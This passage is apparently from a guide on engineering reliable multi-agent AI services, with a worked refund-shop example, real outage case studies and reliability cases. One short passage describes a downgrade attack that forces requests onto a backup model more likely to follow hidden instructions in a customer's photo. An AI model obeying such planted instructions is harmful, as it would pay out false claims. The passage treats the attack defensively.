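A circuit breaker stops all calls to a component when too many fail, perhaps half of the last 20. After a pause it allows a trial call and, if that succeeds, resumes normal traffic. The Amazon Builders' Library warns that this switching between two modes is hard to test and can delay recovery. It recommends a token bucket instead, a form of retry budget in which each retry uses a token. Clients can retry freely while tokens remain, and then only at a fixed rate. *Retry behavior* describes a similar quota among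 the default settings of AWS's software for developers.

Attackers can also cause retry storms, and *RetryGuard* (2025) covers both accidental and deliberate ones. It finds that the retry rate rises steeply as soon as load exceeds capacity, so counting retries over a short period gives a clear warning.

### A payment whose confirmation is lost

Budgets limit the number of retries, but even one retry can be unsafe. Suppose the payment server sends a customer €60 and its confirmation gets lost. The harness can't distinguish this from a payment that never happened. If it doesn't retry, the customer may get nothing, and if it does, she may get €120.

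The remedy is the payment key mentioned in the first section, which engineers call an idempotency key. It has to stay the same across retries:

1. The harness creates a key for the refund, saves it with the complete payment request, and sends both to the payment server.
2. The server records the key, pays €60 and saves its reply.
3. The reply gets lost, and the harness reaches its timeout.
4. The harness sends the saved request again with the same key.
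5. The server finds the key in its records and returns the saved reply without paying again.

The server must record the key and the payment as a single operation. Otherwise, a crash between the two could still lead to a second payment. The server must also keep the key until no more retries can arrive. The shop may queue payments for up to 24 hours, so deleting keys after 24 hours would remove some of them too soon.

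If the key is derived from the request's text, a model that rewords the request when retrying can cause a duplicate payment. For example, "Refund €60.00 for torn coat, order 8812" and "Order 8812, damaged coat, pay €60" produce different keys, so the server pays both. The same happens if the model invents a new key for each attempt. The harness should therefore create the key and resend the saved request without involving the model. If a known key arrives with a different amount, the server should refuse the payment and raise an alarm.

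A key can also be too broad. If the shop uses only the order number as the key, a customer who returns a coat in March and a scarf from the same order in April gets only the first refund. The server treats the second request as a repeat and ignores it without raising an alert.

### Checkpoints, logs and compensation

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. If the policy agent crashes, the service can reload the case file from the previous step and continue instead of restarting the case. Each checkpoint takes storage and a little time. But a checkpoint preserves any error in the file. If the records agent has wrongly entered €80 as the price paid, every later checkpoint will contain that error.

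Restoring a checkpoint can also cause a duplicate payment, because a checkpoint saved before the payment contains no record of it. The service therefore needs a log that survives a crash. The harness writes an entry before each external action and another when it receives the outcome. If it restarts and finds a payment with no recorded outcome, it first queries the payment server for the payment's status.

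A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an earlier one. If the service has booked a courier and reserved a replacement coat before it refuses a claim, it can cancel the courier and release the coat. Compensating transactions can fail too, so they need their own keys and log entries.

Some acts, such as paying money or disclosing an address, cannot be reliably undone, so they should come last, after every check. Reid and colleagues also list a cancellation window among their controls. The shop could hold payments above €200 for an hour, although this delays honest customers and helps only if someone notices the mistake within that hour.

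### Services that are up but wrong

In *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, a July 2026 proposal from Nokia Bell Labs, Erman, Francini and Papadis consider which records a system needs for this kind of recovery. They are concerned with services that appear healthy while they act on stale information, repeat an external action, make only part of a change, or enter a fallback mode that relaxes the rules. Their example is an agent that sets up network connections with delay guarantees. If the agent reserves capacity in a partner's network and then changes its plan, the operator has to know whether it released that reservation.

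Under the proposal, engineers describe what a service may do and derive a reliability profile from that. The profile specifies which actions need authorisation, an idempotency key or a means of compensation, and which records must survive. A separate program, the observer, compares the records with the profile while the service runs. It reports missing records as well as visible errors, so a payment with no logged approval would raise an alarm even if the amount was right. To save storage, the system normally keeps a short record and adds detail when it detects warning signs such as repeated retries.

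The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally. Erman and colleagues plan to compare their adaptive record with a full trace and a fixed minimal record, and they state what would refute each of their five hypotheses. For example, the claim that the adaptive record saves storage fails if it is nearly as large as the full trace in ordinary operation. They exclude attacks and fabricated evidence from the proposal's scope, so the design offers no assurance against someone who can write false entries in the log. The shop can use the proposal to decide which records to keep, but not to estimate how many failures an observer would catch.

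### Matching the recovery to the fault

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (June 2026) tests whether recovery works better when it depends on the type of fault. Its orchestrator classifies each failure, then retries after a timeout, repairs a malformed request, refreshes stale information or checks contradictory evidence against another source. A budget limits these attempts, and a verifier checks the result.

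The main test compared five methods over 9,000 runs, using 100 synthetic tasks and seven types of fault: timeouts, unavailable tools, malformed outputs, changed data formats, partial responses, stale context and contradictory evidence. A ReAct-style method alternates between reasoning and acting, while full replanning discards the failed attempt and starts from a new plan. A separate test replaced correct tool outputs with plausible wrong ones.

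| Method | Success in the main test | Success with one recovery attempt allowed | Silent failures with plausible wrong outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed workflow | 70.1% | – | 15.2% |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 85.3% | 14.6% |
| ReAct-style | 94.1% | – | 13.2% |
| Full replanning | 93.8% | 88.2% | 15.5% |
| Self-healing | 98.8% | 94.0% | 0% (17.6% without the verifier) |

Self-healing's advantage over retrying alone was largest when only one recovery attempt was available. With five attempts, retrying alone reached 99.2% and self-healing 100%. Choosing the right response therefore matters most when attempts are expensive or risky, as they are with payments.

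The 0% figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the verifier used the benchmark's own success criteria. The refund shop has no answer key for new requests, so its verifier can catch a plausible but wrong price only if it has access to the right one.

The comparison has other weaknesses. A fixed program, not a live language model, carried out the tasks, and the same researchers designed the tasks, the faults and the recovery rules. The random seed for each fault depends partly on the method, although the researchers describe the faults as matched across methods. The methods without a verifier had no way to detect plausible wrong outputs, so with identical faults they should have failed equally often. Their failure rates ranged from 13.2% to 17.6%, which suggests that they faced different faults.

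In a small test with a live model, self-healing, retrying alone and full replanning each succeeded in 30 out of 30 runs. This shows that the orchestrator can work with a live model, but not that it does better than retrying alone.

### Checking what the agents pass on

Catching plausible errors without an answer key requires checks on the content of messages. Structured handoffs, which use forms instead of free-text summaries, let a program reject a message with a missing or badly formatted value. Reid and colleagues quote GitHub's engineers, who attributed failures in free-text handoffs to "missing structure, not model capability". The refund form should require the agent to write "none" in the field for earlier compensation if there was none, because a blank could mean that the agent never checked.

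Required fields can lead an agent to invent values, since an invented value can pass the format check. The shop therefore also needs source checks. Each value should carry the ID of its source record and the time the agent read it, so that a program can fetch the record and check the value against it.

It is even safer if the agent never handles the value. Reid and colleagues describe a privacy control in which agents pass placeholders and a trusted program inserts the real data. The same method could protect amounts. The policy agent would approve "the price paid for item 1 of order 8812", and the payment program would look up the €60 itself.

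A validator should be independent of the agent it checks in both method and data source. The comparison of refunds with card receipts, described earlier, meets both conditions. However, it will also stop some valid refunds, such as those for orders paid partly with a gift card. If it wrongly stops 1% of the 18,000 monthly payments, reviewers get 180 extra cases, which fits within their allowance of 4,500.

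### Choosing a degraded mode

When a component is unavailable, the shop has four main options:

- A second model keeps decisions fast, but only if the shop has already tested it with the same prompts and refund rules. It may also share causes of failure with the first.
- Cached answers are suitable for questions about opening hours or the return period. They are unsafe for payments, because an old order record may omit a recent refund.
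- Human review handles unusual cases well, but the shop's reviewers can decide only about 150 a day.
- Stopping prevents wrong payments at the cost of making every customer wait.

A degraded mode can fail because it rarely runs. Google warns that unused code often doesn't work, and recommends regularly running a few servers close to overload to test the degraded mode. The shop could send a small share of ordinary requests through the backup model each week and have a person check the decisions before any payment. It should also raise an alarm whenever the service enters a degraded mode, which could otherwise go unnoticed for days.

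### Failing open and failing closed

When a check is unavailable, a system that fails open continues without it, and a system that fails closed stops. A fire exit should unlock in a power cut, for example, but a bank vault should stay locked. The right choice depends on whether continuing without the check or stopping would do more harm.

Average figures can make failing open look cheap. The shop's identity service is down for about 43 minutes a month, which affects 30 requests. If 1% of those were fraudulent claims for €60, skipping the identity check would cost about €18 a month, while failing closed would delay 30 customers.

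This calculation holds only if fraud and outages are unrelated. An attacker could overload the identity service and then submit hundreds of false claims while the check is off. The €500 limit per account wouldn't help, because the shop could no longer verify who was making the claims. Only the hourly cap would remain, so the shop could lose €10,000 in an hour.

Security engineers call this a downgrade attack, because the attacker forces a system to use a weaker fallback. A customer might send a photograph so large that the main model times out, knowing that the backup model is more likely to follow hidden instructions. Skipping a verifier when it is slow would create the same opportunity.

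Erman and colleagues require that a fallback "must never silently weaken the safeguards for safety, authorization, or auditability". They are concerned with accidents, but the rule is at least as important against attackers. A degraded mode should restrict what the service can do and leave the checks unchanged. For example, the backup model might decide only claims up to €50, with the receipt check still in place. If one account repeatedly triggers the fallback, its requests should go to a reviewer.

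Attackers can also exploit failing closed, by causing outages that block honest customers or flood the reviewers with cases. Such outages are usually less harmful than unlimited false payments. Payments and access to customer files should therefore fail closed, but a satisfaction survey can fail open.

### The refund service, redesigned

The new design changes six parts of the service:

- The web form submits each request once and shows its progress. When the queue gets too long, the form still accepts claims but promises an answer the next day.
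- Only the layer directly above a failing component retries, with backoff, random delay and a 10% budget. The harness stops the model from repeating failed calls.
- Agents exchange structured case files with the customer's original message attached, and every value names its source.
- The harness logs each payment before sending it and creates the idempotency key. The payment program looks up the amount and compares it with the card receipt.
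- The payment program keeps a ledger of all refunds for each item, including queued payments and compensation from the shop's stores. It rejects any payment that would bring the total above the price paid, and sends the case to a reviewer.
- After an outage, the service releases 100 queued payments an hour. At €60 each, these come to €6,000, and ordinary payments add about €1,500, so the total stays below the hourly cap. A backlog of 250 payments takes two and a half hours to clear.

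By the earlier estimate, the old design duplicated 18 of the 36 payments that timed out each month. The fixed key prevents all 18 duplicates.

However, a customer who hears nothing may write again, and the controller may then open a new case with a new key, which the earlier estimate didn't include. If this happens with one in ten of the 36 customers, it adds 3.6 attempted duplicate refunds a month. The ledger stops them unless the two refunds together are no more than the price paid. If one refund in five is for half the price or less, 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72 duplicates a month get through, assuming that customers with small refunds write again no more often than others. At worst, all 3.6 would get through.

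The ledger also helps with the lost €30. If the store recorded that €30, the program rejects a further payment of €60 because the total would exceed the coat's price. If stores record nine out of ten such payments, the 30 wrong payments a month fall to 3. The two failure modes together then cause about 3.7 wrong payments a month, down from 48 and within the allowance of 30. The shop can check the guesses behind these figures by dropping payment confirmations in its test copy and having invented customers write again.

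The ledger is a new dependency. While it is unavailable, the service has to queue payments, and that time counts toward the 7.2 hours a month the specification allows in degraded modes.

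## Why reliability in operation differs from reliability in tests

The refund shop's figures so far come from test requests, injected faults and informed guesses. A service with good figures from these sources can still do worse in use, because operation changes conditions that a test holds constant. Customers send a different mix of requests. Traffic is heavier, and several suppliers may fail together or change their components. Human reviewers fall behind, and no answer key shows which results were wrong. Incidents from 2025 and 2026 illustrate each of these causes.

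### A different mix of requests

Suppose the refund service succeeds on 99% of common requests and 80% of rare ones, such as refunds for orders paid partly with a gift card. If rare requests make up 5% of the total, the overall success rate is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% = 98.05%

After a gift-card promotion, their share might rise to 30%:

0.70 × 99% + 0.30 × 80% = 93.3%

The failure rate more than triples, from about 2% to 6.7%, although the service handles each kind of request exactly as well as before.

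The shop can predict this drop if it has measured each kind separately, but an ordinary test set makes the prediction imprecise. A random sample of 1,000 requests contains only about 50 rare ones. If 40 of those succeed, the true success rate on rare requests could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. That uncertainty hardly affects the overall rate while rare requests are 5% of traffic, but if they rise to 30%, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 96%. Testing 500 rare requests would narrow that range to about 92–94%, so the shop should make rare requests a much larger share of its tests than they are of its current traffic.

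The calculation also assumes that the success rate on each kind of request stays the same when that kind becomes more common, which isn't always true.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

Waymo's driverless cars treat an unpowered traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars passed more than 7,000 unpowered lights that day, but they requested confirmation faster than the remote workers could answer.

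Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, and cars waiting for an answer stood still at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo had been returning some cars to its depot since about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended its ride service and sped up the parking and recall of its cars. It resumed service in most areas the next day.

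Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these stops had unrelated causes, such as ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 instances. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops rather than cars.

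SFCTA reports that, in addition to the passenger delays, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters had trouble reaching two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also became overloaded. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

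Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The confirmation procedure dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Each request was easy to answer, but Waymo had never received so many at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks. It is unclear how much this contributed, since Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog.

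A simulation with a third of the city's traffic signals dark and the real number of remote staff answering requests would probably have exposed the problem. Outsiders can't calculate when the staff would have become overloaded, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests for help at dark traffic lights. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, and a company manager told ABC7 News that cars there don't need to ask for help at dark traffic lights (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should prevent the backlog, but it also removes a human check when the streets are unusually disorderly. Waymo would need evidence that its cars are safe enough at those intersections without the check.

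The refund service has the same weakness. If a new rule were ambiguous enough to make the policy agent hand off 60% of requests, 600 cases a day would reach reviewers who can decide only 150. A laboratory test in which someone answers every hand-off immediately would not reveal the backlog.

### Load and hardware that the tests left out

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365 failed for almost 24 hours. Most affected users couldn't open their Exchange Online mailboxes. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, attributed the outage to three factors, which ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes at length:

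- A software update in July had introduced a defect into the gateway servers, which carry traffic to Microsoft 365 services. Under certain workloads, it made a server stop responding.
- About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, switched from another gateway to the one that also serves Exchange Online. Such switches are routine.
- Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before.

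The update had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and mostly weaker machines with fewer processor cores, whereas the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. A better test would have run the newest machines with the extra Teams traffic and reduced capacity. But it is hard to know which combination to test, because ten unusual conditions can form 120 different sets of three.

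The failure spread through a mechanism meant to prevent outages. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to healthy servers, which then failed. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A separate fault disabled the safeguards that should have confined the failure to one part of the network.

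Users began to notice the problem at 16:20 UTC. By 19:20, Microsoft's engineers had identified a shortage of working servers, not a surge in traffic, as the cause, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which draws on the company's report. Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back online, as in the metastable failures described earlier. The normal rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse a change made months before, so engineers had to patch and restart the servers in groups. The main disruption ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November.

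The outage also affected AI services whose own models were working. OpenAI and Anthropic reported errors in the connectors that let their models read Microsoft 365 data. An agent that reads refund requests from a shop's Outlook mailbox would have received none, and testing the agent alone would not have revealed this problem.

Microsoft published a preliminary incident report for its customers on 16 November and later a full one, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). The three factors are the company's official explanation, but no independent investigation has confirmed them. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes. It plans to divide the gateway into smaller failure zones and change how Teams traffic moves after a failure.

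Other explanations circulated because several large systems failed within days of each other. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* lists failures at the US aviation regulator, the bank JPMorgan Chase and Apple, among others. Some of the specialists it quotes suspect that AI contributes indirectly by helping people find vulnerabilities faster, which leaves engineers less time to test the patches. This is plausible but still conjecture. The causes given so far include overloaded old equipment, a software bug at the bank and a faulty internal update, and nobody has shown a link between them.

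### Three AI providers on one morning

A second model provider may not protect a shop from outages at the first, because both can fail at around the same time. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had disruptions within a few hours. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. The table combines the companies' explanations, from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), with peaks in US user reports to the website Downdetector, from the Romanian news site Gândul.

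| Service | Cause given by the company | Timing (Pacific Time) | Peak in US user reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Routing error | 7:43 to about 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | Almost 38,000 |
| Claude | "Infrastructure issue" | Ended by 9:16 a.m. | 1,417 |
| Grok | Outage at a computing centre in Memphis | About three and a half hours for some services | About 1,400 |
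| Gemini | Google confirmed no general outage | – | About 435 |

The failures overlapped but didn't start together. According to ChannelNews' *AI Outage*, Grok's problems began about an hour and a half before ChatGPT's.

Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, confirmed one dependency when it attributed its problems to those at Grok and Claude, as IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* noted. It is unknown whether the three providers shared a cause. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to "impacted compute partners", which encouraged speculation about a shared supplier. Users who leave a failed chatbot for a rival could also overload the rival, although this is not among the stated causes. By the following day, none of the companies had published a detailed account of the root cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping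 Service Outages* therefore leaves open whether the failures were a coincidence or came from a shared dependency that outsiders cannot see.

The answer affects how much a backup is worth. If two providers are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down for about one minute in a 30-day month (0.005² × 43,200 minutes). The reported times suggest that the disruptions to ChatGPT and Claude overlapped for at least 20 minutes, which is more than independent failures would produce in a year and a half on average. One morning can't establish how strongly the providers' failures are related, especially since people noticed it because it was unusual. The disruptions were also partial, and the reports about OpenAI concern ChatGPT and Codex, so a shop that uses a model through OpenAI's API may have been unaffected. Still, the shop shouldn't assume that its two providers fail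 independently until it has compared their outage records.

### Counting outage reports

The broadest field data on AI outages comes from Ookla, which owns Downdetector. It analysed 3.72 million US reports, made from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud platforms, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure.

Ookla counted a day as high-disruption when a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports six such days across four AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

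These figures are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many requests succeeded. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = users × share of users affected × share of affected users who report it

If a service's users increase tenfold, reports can therefore rise tenfold even though the service fails at the same rate. The number of users also distorts comparisons between services. On 3 September, ChatGPT's peak in reports was about 27 times Claude's, but its outage wasn't necessarily 27 times as severe.

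Measuring each service against its own median corrects for differences in size between services but not for growth. Suppose a service gets 10 reports a day for 240 days. It then has 15 times as many users and the same failure rate, so it gets 150 reports a day for the remaining 231 days. Its median is 10, so the threshold is 100, and all of the last 231 days count as high-disruption days.

Claude's record resembles this example. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady flow from mid-July, as adoption rose. If the first 196 days were all quieter than the later ones, the median falls among the quietest 15% of days after mid-July. The threshold for Claude would then have been ten times the number of reports on a quiet day, which a popular service can exceed much more easily.

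Growth in Claude's use doesn't explain the whole increase. The other three services had 12 high-disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, at least twice as many as a year earlier, when all four services together had six. But their user numbers may have grown too. Different measures can also conflict. ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports in the data, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025, yet its median was lower in April 2026 than in April 2025.

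According to the data, more people now notice and report AI outages. This helps in judging how much disruption outages cause, but not whether a typical request is more likely to fail. The data also leaves out most silent failures.

### A data file that stopped a network

Components keep changing after the tests end, and some changes don't look like software releases. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a bot. The model reads a file of *features*, the traits of a request that it uses to predict this. Cloudflare refreshes the file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network.

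On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), the query that builds a feature file didn't specify which part of the database to search, so it began to return duplicates. The file normally had about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the limit set in the software that reads it. The software crashed, and websites that depended on it returned error pages. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors networks from outside, observed the errors from about 11:30 UTC.

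An automated test detected the problem within three minutes of the first customer errors, but finding the cause took about two hours. The database change was only partly complete, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time. At 14:30 UTC they restored an older file and most traffic recovered. A backlog of login attempts and retries then overloaded the customer dashboard, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

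The same bad file caused visible errors in the newer version of Cloudflare's software but not in an older one. Customers on the older version saw no error pages, but the model gave every visitor a score of zero, which marks likely bots, so any site that blocked bots would have blocked real people too.

Loading an oversized file into a test copy of the software would have revealed the crash. Sending each new file to a few machines first would have limited the crash, but it would also have slowed the response when attackers change their methods. Cloudflare distributes the file quickly to avoid that delay. The company now plans to check its own files as strictly as it checks input from users, and to add switches that turn individual features off.

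The refund shop's equivalents are its refund rules, prompts and search index, all of which staff can change without touching any code.

### Wrong answers from a working service

Cloudflare's error pages triggered an alarm within minutes. When a service keeps answering but its answers get worse, detection can take weeks. In August and September 2025, three faults reduced the quality of Claude's answers while the service stayed up. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

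- From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. A routine change in how traffic was distributed on 29 August made the problem worse, and at the peak two days later it affected 16%.
- From 25 August, a faulty configuration sometimes gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
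- In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration. An older workaround had concealed this fault, and engineers had removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many more, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server.

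Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation. It opened an investigation late in the month. Engineers reversed the faulty configuration on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, but the routing correction didn't reach every platform until 18 September. They withdrew the faulty token-selection code in stages between 4 and 12 September.

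Anthropic says its benchmarks, spot checks and small trial releases missed the faults for several reasons. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still pass. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

The first fault was particularly hard to detect because it was small. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the average score would have dropped by only 0.8 points. In the laboratory study by Bjarnason and colleagues, reliably detecting a one-point difference took about 36 full passes through a 500-task test. A test before release couldn't have found the increase to 16%, because a later change to live traffic caused it.

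Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which might have caught the second fault before release. A simpler test for the routing fault would have been to send short requests through the live system and see which servers answered them.

Laboratory tests have answer keys, so testers can count every wrong answer in the same way. In operation, the number of errors counted depends on who complains. A customer who receives €20 too little from the refund service may complain, but one who receives €20 too much has no reason to. If the shop relied on complaints, it would underestimate its error rate and conclude that most errors were underpayments.

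### How teams keep agents reliable in production

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked developers how organisations manage to use agents if laboratory results are a poor guide. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and received 306 responses to an online survey. Their main results come from the interviews and from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use, which covered 26 fields, including finance, technology and health care.

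Most of these teams limit what their agents can do. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. Some agents can only read data and write reports for engineers. Others can make changes, but the changes have to pass automatic checks in an isolated copy of the system before they reach the live one. About half of the surveyed systems serve the organisation's own employees, who can catch mistakes before they reach a customer.

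People also do most of the evaluation. Of the 31 who answered, 74% rely on human checking and 52% use a language model as a judge, often together with people. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams have no benchmark with expected answers. They instead compare versions on real users, collect feedback and monitor the live system. For some tasks the feedback comes late. One team's agents handle insurance approvals, and the team discovers their mistakes only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

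The interviews also confirm that component changes cause problems in practice. Prompts and checks become tuned to one model's behaviour, so switching to a newer, more capable model can break a working system. At least one team therefore keeps running old models alongside new ones.

The sample probably overrepresents successful teams. The researchers began with their own professional contacts and recruited survey respondents through Berkeley events, an online course and social media. They looked for systems that had reached real users, so projects that failed before that stage are missing. Some companies could not take part because of their own policies. All questions were optional, so some percentages rest on a few dozen answers. The researchers describe the results as qualitative evidence about how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

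The study also records practices rather than failure rates, so it can't show that short runs and human checks made these systems more reliable. It does suggest that a deployed agent may seem more dependable than its benchmark scores would predict because people correct it and it is restricted to work that suits it. The refund service has fewer of these protections, because it pays outside customers, normally without human approval. The shop therefore can't assume that the service will do as well as the systems in the survey.

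### Whether the gap has a size

Measuring the gap would require failure rates from both tests and operation, for the same configuration and with the same definition of failure. None of the field evidence provides such a pair. Ookla has reports but no count of requests. Waymo disclosed 1,593 stops and more than 7,000 crossings of dark signals, but their ratio would be meaningless because many of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals. Anthropic published the share of requests that went to the wrong servers but not the share of answers that were wrong as a result. The incidents are also a biased sample, since companies investigate and explain their worst failures and rarely publish records of ordinary weeks.

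No general figure is therefore available, and one may never be very useful, because the gap depends on how well each test matched the actual use. Operators can measure the gap for a single service. Suppose the refund service scored 98% in tests, and an audit of 3,000 live requests during the gift-card promotion finds 91% correct, a gap of seven points. Recalculating the test result for the real mix of requests gives 93.3%, so the changed mix accounts for 4.7 points. The remaining 2.3 points would come from everything else, such as load, changed components and overworked reviewers.

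Even this estimate needs enough tests of rare requests. With only 50, the recalculated figure could be from 89% to 96%, so the remaining 2.3-point difference might be sampling error. With 500, the range is 92–94%, while the audit's range is about 90–92%. The shop would then have good evidence that something besides the mix of requests had gone wrong.

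## Deciding on release, then monitoring and repairing

Tests can't fully predict how the refund service will behave in operation, so the shop has to decide whether to release it with incomplete evidence. The shop should write down why it expects the service to be reliable, then watch for signs that those reasons no longer hold.

### The reliability case

A reliability case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets its reliability requirement within its operational envelope. It resembles the safety case, which Hawkins (2025) traces in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* to inquiries into disasters such as the 1957 Windscale reactor fire and the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire. Pan and colleagues recommend writing a reliability case before giving an AI system more autonomy.

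Suppose the shop runs its redesigned service for three days on copies of all live requests, without sending any payments, and reviewers check every result. Its reliability case might look like this:

| Part | Refund service |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | At most 1% of requests end in a wrong outcome, and at most 0.1% in a wrong or duplicate payment |
| Envelope | Identified customers, orders of up to €500, up to 250 requests an hour, sale orders below 2.2% of requests |
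| Evidence | 18 wrong outcomes and no wrong payments in 3,000 trial requests; no duplicates in tests that dropped payment confirmations |
| Argument | The trial used ordinary traffic from inside the envelope, so its error rates should carry over to live use. The payment program blocks repeated payments and refunds above the price paid |
| Known gaps | Few gift-card orders, no sale period, and no deliberate attacks |
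| Changes that make the evidence expire | A new model version, prompt, refund rule, search index or tool server; traffic outside the envelope |

The test results are good enough on paper. With 18 wrong outcomes in 3,000 requests, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.9%. The 0.1% limit on wrong payments required 2,995 runs without one, and the shop just met this with none in 3,000 requests.

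The trial showed that the agents chose the right sums, but a reviewer should object that it sent no payments and so provided no evidence about duplicate payments. Hawkins calls this kind of objection undercutting, because it challenges the link between the evidence and the claim without showing that the claim is false. A rebuttal would be direct evidence against the claim, such as a bank statement showing two refunds for one coat.

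The shop could respond by limiting the claim to decisions. Or it could send real payments for a quarter of its traffic and compare them each night with the card processor's records. Covering 3,000 requests this way would take 12 days. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a template for recording such objections, with fields for the parts of the case that an objection affects and for its source. The source is included so that readers can tell objections with empirical support from hypothetical ones.

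A case with many parts needs very strong support for each one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The fragment had seven parts, all necessary. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would need about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such confidence where the parts depend on judgements about future events, but they found that trying to estimate it improved the case. The shop could do the same informally by asking which line of its table it is least confident in.

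### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

People who write a reliability case usually want to release the system, so they may look for evidence in its favour and overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is the best-known critic of safety cases and examined their role in regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). According to Hawkins, she also objects that teams often treat the case as paperwork and write it after the design is finished, too late to influence it.

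The 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan illustrates all three problems. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". But he concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss, so the review supports improving safety cases as much as it supports Leveson's criticism.

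Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject the idea that teams only write them at the end of development, but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

The usual response is to build challenge into the process. Hawkins asks the writers to look for serious objections each time they add a level of detail, and then has people outside the project look for more. In his insulin pump example, the list of hazards initially contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The writers add allergic reaction because experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials. Barrett and colleagues want some of the challengers to come from outside the company,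 with the explicit goal of finding flaws.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) notes that external review is a good defence but usually happens late and only periodically. It proposes that the team also write a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. For the refund service, a countercase might begin with "More than 0.1% of requests will end in a wrong payment, because customers who get no reply write again."

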